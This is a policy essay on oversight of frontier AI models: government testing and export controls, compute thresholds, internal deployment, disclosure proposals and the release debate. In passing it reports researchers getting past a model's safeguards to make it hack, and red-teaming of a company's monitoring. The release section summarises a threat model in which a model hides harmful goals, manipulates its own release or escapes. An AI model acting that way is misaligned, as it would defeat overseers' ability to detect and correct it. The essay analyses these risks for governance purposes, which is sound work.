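The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directed federal agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

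A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, so the framework can cover a model that is never released. But a developer that doesn't plan to release a model has little reason to ask. The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model could transform mathematics or AI research without qualifying. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell what inference budget the testers use.

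*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the framework by early August. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

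DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The government may now know a good deal about some unreleased models, but the public can't check how much.

### The June withdrawal

Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it could also act without a developer's consent. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving a government directive to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government did not publish the directive.

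Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the export-control order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform hacking tasks. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

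The Commerce Department relied on two export-control provisions, one for emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An essay in Harvard Law Review questions whether those provisions fit the order. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the order targeted the models themselves rather than any particular output. No court had to settle the question, because the department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

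The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use, but only by nationality. As reported, it left American employees free to keep using both models. If they did, the withdrawal gave Anthropic a larger internal lead for about 19 days. It had little effect on overall public capability, since GPT-5.5 Pro was still on sale and scored 0.8 points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index.

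At the government's request, OpenAI also offered its next release, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, according to Mayer Brown. The request therefore caused at least some of the lag before that model's public release.

The think tank Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. An article in Lawfare argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress will have to set the standards. Both concerns are mainly about access for people outside the company. Such pressure can even widen the internal lead, because a developer can avoid much of it by not releasing a model.

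### Thresholds that count only training

California, New York and the EU use training compute to decide which models their laws cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These thresholds made sense when training largely determined what a model could do. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens them, because a developer can make a model more capable after training by using more compute to run it.

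Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold in the two states. By Ord's exchange rate, a tenfold inference budget could make it perform like a model trained with three to ten times as many operations, or 1.2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. Both states would cover a model trained with that many, but this model's official training compute would still be 4 × 10^25.

The state laws count some inference, because their totals include reinforcement learning. They are less clear about compute that one model uses to find good answers for another to learn from. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on that search and 5 × 10^25 on training the new model, only the combined total would exceed the threshold.

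The threshold probably matters less for whether the law covers the largest developers' best models, since many of them exceed it anyway. The bigger problem is that a developer can run a covered model with 1,000 times the usual inference budget and owe the state no additional report, unless the developer's own framework calls for a new assessment. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and it could propose one that takes inference into account.

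### Tests at a single budget

A safety test has a similar weakness if it uses only one inference budget. If each independent attempt at a hacking task has a 0.5% chance of success, an evaluator who allows ten attempts has a 5% chance of seeing the model succeed, and will probably report that the model can't do the task. A developer that makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. It would also know when it had succeeded, because a working attack is easy to recognise.

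For example, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures only by spending more than the $300 limit of the main comparison, so a report based on attempts within that limit would have missed both. A safety test could likewise miss a dangerous ability that appears only at twice the tested budget, an amount any developer could afford.

Testing at several compute budgets would show whether performance still rises with more compute. If ten times the compute barely changes the score, a developer's larger budget probably adds little on that task. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on what the developer can do. That bound also comes from only one setup, and the developer may have a better one.

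A test can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. As inference gets cheaper, a result that needs an exceptional budget today may cost an ordinary amount a year later. Evaluators should therefore test with larger budgets than are typical now, even if they care only about what customers will be able to do.

### A research model that nobody sells

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these laws deal with internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that can't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. A hypothetical case shows how serious each gap is. A large developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its researchers in California use it from January to July to write code and run experiments. They retrain it every week and gradually raise its inference budget tenfold. The company then retires the model without selling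 it.

California's law clearly applies to internal use, and developers must send summaries of their assessments however extensive that use is. Kwon and Casper object that the law never defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could argue that its use falls short. But that word appears only in the requirement that a developer's framework explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively. Developers can still decide when to make an assessment, since the law requires a summary of "any assessment", but they can be fined for not following their own frameworks.

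The other rules leave larger gaps in coverage. New York's law would not apply to the model unless some of the work took place there. The EU rules probably wouldn't apply if the model weren't used in Europe, and even if it were, the developer could invoke the exception for internal processes. The federal framework would cover the model only if the company volunteered it.

The second gap is serious in every jurisdiction. A developer that retrains its model weekly would produce about 13 versions between one summary and the next. Its budget might rise tenfold in ten steps of 26% each. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer can treat each small change as immaterial and never reassess the total. This warning applies even to the EU code, which lets the developer judge whether a change is material.

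A major advance can also happen between two reports. OpenAI proved the Navier–Stokes result less than two weeks after it started training a new model. A regulator receiving quarterly summaries might have learned of such a model months after the public did.

The third gap is the most harmful because it limits what regulators can do about the other two. California would receive a company-written summary without the underlying evaluation data, and has no independent way to check it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can ask for documents about it. For example, a federal bill from September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but the department might never have a reason to ask about a purely internal model.

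An employee could tell regulators what a developer has not disclosed, but SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves critical safety risks. A researcher who only used the model would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. METR read non-public reports at Anthropic's invitation, and has probably seen more evidence about that company's unreleased models than SB 53 entitles California to see. In nuclear power, by contrast, government inspectors work at the plants and have real-time access to monitoring data.

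### The case for exempting research

Developers have to run a model to learn whether it is dangerous. If every run required a completed risk assessment, they would need test results before they could begin testing. Safety researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave and remove safeguards to see what a model can do. Kwon and Casper accept that a narrow exemption could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

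A detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and a government office that stored such reports would be an attractive target for spies. Kwon and Casper reply that other high-stakes industries let regulators check confidential information without making it public. That is a persuasive long-term answer, but such checks require secure facilities and technical staff that a state emergency office may not have.

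New York's law already exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, and both states put lighter duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue. These provisions depend on who is doing the work, which is fairly easy to verify. An exemption for research at a frontier developer would be much harder to limit, because a model that helps build its successor is both a research project and a working tool. If the developer made the classification itself, it could count almost any internal use as research.

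The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest evidence against a broad exemption. In that incident, an OpenAI security test involving an unreleased model harmed outsiders who had never used the model, even though testing is one of the activities for which an exemption is easiest to justify.

Even without an exemption, a break-in like this might not count as a critical safety incident in California. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, it would qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code is broader here because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even when the model is never released.

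An exemption based on containment would fit the risk better than one based on purpose. Thousands of agents with internet access can hurt many people outside the company even if it runs them only as a test, whereas a small experiment on an isolated machine can hurt few, whether or not it has commercial value.

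## What should developers disclose, and should they release sooner?

Developers already have most of the figures that would show how far ahead of their customers they are. Researchers have proposed several kinds of report that would disclose some of these figures. Most of the proposals aim to make internal use safer, so they cover monitoring and oversight in much more detail than dates and inference budgets.

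### Questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer at least every 90 days, and sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. The questions fall into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the answer would reveal about the internal lead |
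|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in fields such as hacking? | Its rough size in those fields |
| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? | Whether staff delegate longer tasks than customers do |
| Safety mitigations | Has the developer tested whether models can fool its monitoring? | Very little |
| Governance | How many employees have access, and which uses are forbidden? | How widely the company uses its best models |

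One of the capability questions is what share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models. The answer would not isolate unreleased models, because Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment includes models on sale. A company with no unreleased models could therefore report a share near 100%. Asking for the share that goes to unreleased models would fix this.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal deployment had lasted, but gave this lower priority than tasks, autonomy and monitoring, which makes sense for managing risk. But the start date is the most useful fact a developer could disclose for measuring the release lag, and reporting it takes almost no effort.

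The paper picks out four questions for companies that find the full list too burdensome. Three are about monitoring, safeguards and human review of changes to the training process. The fourth is about how internal models' capabilities diverge "broadly" from those of public models, which a company could answer in one vague sentence.

### Reports on the risk of internal use

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a standard format for the risk reports that California, New York and the EU already require in some form. A developer would have to argue that its internal use is acceptably safe. The report would cover both models that misbehave on their own initiative and employees who misuse or steal a model. The developer would assess whether the model or employee has the means and motive to cause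 harm, and whether access controls and monitoring leave an opportunity to do so.

The developer would have to show only that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems that are already public, not that there is no risk. This makes the lead of internal models over public ones part of the safety argument. In biology, for example, a developer could compare an unreleased model's test scores with those of public models, or run an experiment on how much each model helps people with dangerous tasks.

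Delaney and colleagues want a new report within 14 days whenever a change undermines the previous safety argument, with quarterly reports as a backstop. That is fast by regulatory standards, but some research moves faster. OpenAI's staff began using the Navier–Stokes model on 1 September 2026. If the 14 days had started then, the report would have been due on 15 September, several days after the model produced its proof.

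They list changes that bring a system into scope, including a more capable model, weaker safeguards and a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out, but they don't list a larger inference budget. A developer that gave a released model 100 times the usual budget could argue that it was still the same system, although its abilities might have changed as much as with a new model.

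### Measures of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how often AI-written work contains defects, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

Two of the measures concern money and chips. Capital share is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research. If a company spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on researchers, its capital share is 80%. Spending another $100 million on compute raises the share to about 82%, whether the money goes to inference for agents or to training. Outsiders could tell which only if the company also reported how it divides its compute among activities, which is another of the proposed measures.

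Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how much the compute needed to reach a fixed test score falls each year, ideally for inference as well as training. This could reveal a growing lead that a list of models would not show. If a developer's own cost of reaching a score fell 30-fold in a year while the cheapest public price fell 13-fold, its lead would grow even if all budgets stayed the same.

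They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Such totals could show that developers were moving compute into internal inference, but not which company was ahead. Totals also protect secrets poorly when only a few companies take part. With three companies, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn its two rivals' combined figure.

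### Declaring the inference budget

*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to a model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Regulators could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and usage logs. The poster also proposes logging models' full reasoning in high-risk uses so that auditors can read it.

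The poster's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet the model matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi argues that regulators should therefore govern the inference budget itself, as well as the trained model.

The proposal covers models on sale and would need two changes to cover internal use. First, a developer's staff may have no fixed maximum, so the developer would have to report the largest budget it had used. Second, it would have to report the budget for a whole task rather than a single call, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times and a developer can run many agents at once. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens across around 10,000 agents, an average of about 13 million each. Readers could have learned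 almost nothing about the 130 billion total from the limit on a single call.

Testing only at the maximum budget would also not show how much a model's performance depends on the budget. If a model succeeds at $1,000 per task, customers need to know whether it would also have succeeded at $10.

### A specimen disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. In this invented example, Model A is a company's best public model and Model B is unreleased. The company values both at Model A's list price, because Model B doesn't have one.

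| Item | Disclosure dated 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First internal use of Model B | 14 September 2026 |
| Test | 400 secret programming tasks chosen by an outside evaluator, with the same setup for both models |
| Score at $10 per task | Model A 40%, Model B 50% |
| Score at $100 per task | Model A 52%, Model B 64% |
| Score at $1,000 per task | Model A 58%, Model B 71% |
| Total internal use, September to November | $60 million, including $45 million on Model B |
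| Employees with access | 1,000 |
| Largest budget for one task | $2 million |

At equal budgets, Model B is 10 to 13 points ahead. A customer can match Model B's $10 score by spending $100 on Model A, but Model A scores lower at $1,000 than Model B does at $100. Spending more on Model A can therefore close part of the gap, but customers need the new model to close the rest.

If staff spend $1,000 on a task for which customers spend $10, staff lead by 31 points. Releasing Model B would cut that lead by 10 points, to 21. Raising spending from $10 to $100 adds 14 points to Model B's score, and raising it to $1,000 adds only seven more, so the company probably wouldn't gain much on these tasks by spending $10,000.

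The starting date shows that the release lag is already 11 weeks. Total use over 60 working days averages $1,000 per employee per day. Because the company also disclosed a $2 million run, this average doesn't show that the use was spread across many ordinary tasks. The page can't show whether Model B has sped up the company's research. That would take some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, and even those would leave the answer open to dispute.

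Running the test would cost $888,000 at list prices, with 90% of that spent at the highest budget, $1,000. The total is about 1.5% of the company's internal use for the quarter. If the company ran only 50 of the tasks at the $1,000 budget, the cost would fall to $188,000, but the margin of error on those scores would grow from about five points to 13. A company could reasonably run the full test for each major model and a cheaper version of the test in between.

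### Secrets, rivals and flattering numbers

Companies will object that such reports reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues agree that details of compute use could expose a developer's research strategy, and that naming a new model could let rivals learn about a training run long before release. They suggest delaying publication, rounding figures, or giving the details only to regulators and to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

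Developers have already published close equivalents of the specimen's main items. Anthropic gave the date when staff got Mythos Preview, OpenAI reports its researchers' use in dollars, and ARC Prize published the o3 preview's scores at two budgets while the model was still unreleased. The companies evidently considered these disclosures acceptable, at least when they chose the timing.

Rivals might also respond by speeding up. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company that sees a competitor move compute into internal research will feel compelled to do the same. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, argues nearly the opposite, that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition. Both can be right, because news about a rival would add to the pressure if the rival were further ahead than expected and relieve it if the rival were further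 behind. But secrecy doesn't prevent races, since a rumour led OpenAI to start its Navier–Stokes effort.

The security objection to disclosure is strongest for details of safeguards, and does not apply to a score, a date or a spending total. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and argues that developers need not share everything about their models. Delaney and colleagues would put descriptions of defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because they could help an employee get around those defences. They add that developers should consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report.

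Preventing developers from gaming the figures is harder. A developer that wants investors could choose a test on which its unreleased model does very well, while one that fears regulation could choose a test on which its model barely improves. Letting outsiders choose the tasks prevents both. The starting date is also easy to manipulate if every retrained version counts as a new model, so timing should start with the first version that staff used for real work. Dollar totals change whenever list prices do, so a company could report tokens as well.

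Even honest figures need checking, but Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because written claims could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic, since a developer can leave a misleading impression without making a false claim. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did not convey how close the company's private estimate was to a doubling of research speed.

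Giving outsiders access is a better check than relying on a company's written reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses that a written report from the company could not have included.

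### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI wrote that "we and other companies should be required to publicly track our progress" toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has an interest in a rule that also binds its rivals, since it already publishes many of its own figures. Its November report covers agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments, and a company version of the ECI. Such figures help outsiders even without much detail. For example, Emberson used OpenAI's published record of its researchers' spending to estimate that agent use was doubling monthly.

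The federal proposal would require developers to publish reports on their progress toward self-improvement, with trade secrets removed. Independent assessors would periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments" and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The public might see little of what the assessors found about unreleased models, but the government would no longer depend only on the developer's account.

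A weakness of the proposal is that its duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". If that means models available to outsiders, as it does in California, this provision would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model was unreleased. OpenAI published the proposal in June, a month before the break-in.

A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the proposal for listing its requirements without specifying which must come first. For public tracking, for example, somebody must define the measures before companies can publish comparable figures, and CAISI must certify assessors before they can check the figures. OpenAI has since called again for mandatory national rules and shared measures of self-improvement. Developers could disclose dates of first internal use and scores at several inference budgets sooner,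 since neither needs a new institution.

### The argument for releasing sooner

Disclosure gives people information about a model but not access to it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that holding models back may do more harm than good. The author calls the view tentative and recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

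The post is mainly about the dangers that an AI system, or a small group using AI, could take control away from people. An internal model that does most of a company's research could build a more capable successor and, if it has harmful goals, pass them on. A safety test just before the successor's release may come too late, because a system capable of taking over could also appear safe, influence the decision to release it, or escape. On this view, the important decision is whether to let a model do AI research at all, and delaying its release to customers doesn't stop it from doing that research.

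Delay also has drawbacks. If the public is always months behind, society has less time to understand what AI can do and to respond. Only a few companies and perhaps a few officials have the most capable systems. Outside safety researchers have to study older models, and other people can't use the new ones to improve forecasting or cooperation. Giving access to selected researchers and businesses would help, but the author thinks it would miss most of the benefit.

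The takeover argument mostly concerns future models, since today's agents still need people to set goals and often to correct them. The argument about public understanding already has some support. Outside users proved one of OpenAI's August 2026 results using released models in ordinary chat interfaces. Few people had realised those models were this capable, and a test report from the developer might not have revealed it either.

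However, earlier release would do less to spread power than it first seems. In the specimen, it removes 10 of the 31 points that separate a customer with $10 from a developer with $1,000. For models close to automating AI research, the post goes further and suggests that companies release them before using them for that research. This would eliminate the release lag but leave the advantage from a larger budget.

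### Misuse, theft and help to rivals

The case for delaying release is strongest when a model is the first with some dangerous ability, because defenders get time to repair software or prepare for other attacks before criminals get the same help. According to the post, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect over one to five years is unclear, because regular releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders take part. Long delays can also end in a sudden jump in public capability, and society may be less prepared for that than for several small steps.

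When one company withholds a model from the public, defenders may gain little time. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which tied with Mythos Preview in the British government's hacking tests. If the two models are also equally capable in real attacks, defenders had a head start of only 16 days, although OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented customers from using GPT-5.5's full capabilities. Measured to Fable 5's release on 9 June, the head start was nine weeks.

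The balance also depends on the field. According to the post, biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model that refuses dangerous biology questions hinders defenders less than one that refuses dangerous cybersecurity questions. That favours releasing a model with strong restrictions on biology over keeping it internal.

The author thinks the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it helps rivals' AI research. Competitors could use the model in their own work or train on its answers, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. A developer can try to block such uses, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But safety researchers need much of the same technical help, so the restriction also reduces the benefit of release. It also preserves the developer's lead in AI research, where being ahead can help a developer get further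 ahead.

Theft is a weaker reason to wait, because customers use a model through the developer's servers and never receive its weights. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internal model is no easier than stealing a released one, and may be harder, so delay could offer a little protection. But a model far ahead of anything public is a more attractive target. METR advises developers to secure the weights before developing even more powerful models, which would help whatever the release date.

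For most models, early release with narrow safeguards seems better than a long period of internal use. A short delay is easier to defend when a model has a new and dangerous ability, especially if the developer discloses the model's existence and test results in the meantime. Rules can encourage this by requiring reports when a model is used internally instead of when it is released, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not releasing a model. Charnock and colleagues also prefer regular reports to release-time reports, because much internal work never leads directly to a product.

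### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

The other way to shrink the lead is to limit what developers do with their unreleased models. OpenAI's September report includes a rare measurement of how a company responds to such a limit. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

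These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the restriction. For every 100 chips in use, the change was roughly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

A restriction that more than halved the work on one model therefore reduced the total by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers also reported finding other uses for the chips, which supports the explanation that they switched to other models.

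The data cover only reinforcement learning at one company for one week, so they don't show whether staff also replaced Astra in their daily work with agents. OpenAI had already paused some training in July, and most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August was for testing new security measures. Some of the later fall may have come from those tests ending.

Whether the restriction worked depends on its purpose. It moved a potentially dangerous model into safer conditions and reduced training on it. If the aim had been to slow AI research as a whole, the restriction would have achieved very little, because researchers could use almost all the freed chips for something else.

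Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But a company could restrict its best model, announce that it had slowed down, and keep nearly all its chips working on the next one. To slow research itself, a rule would have to limit total research compute or specify what a company may do with the chips it frees, such as using them to serve customers.
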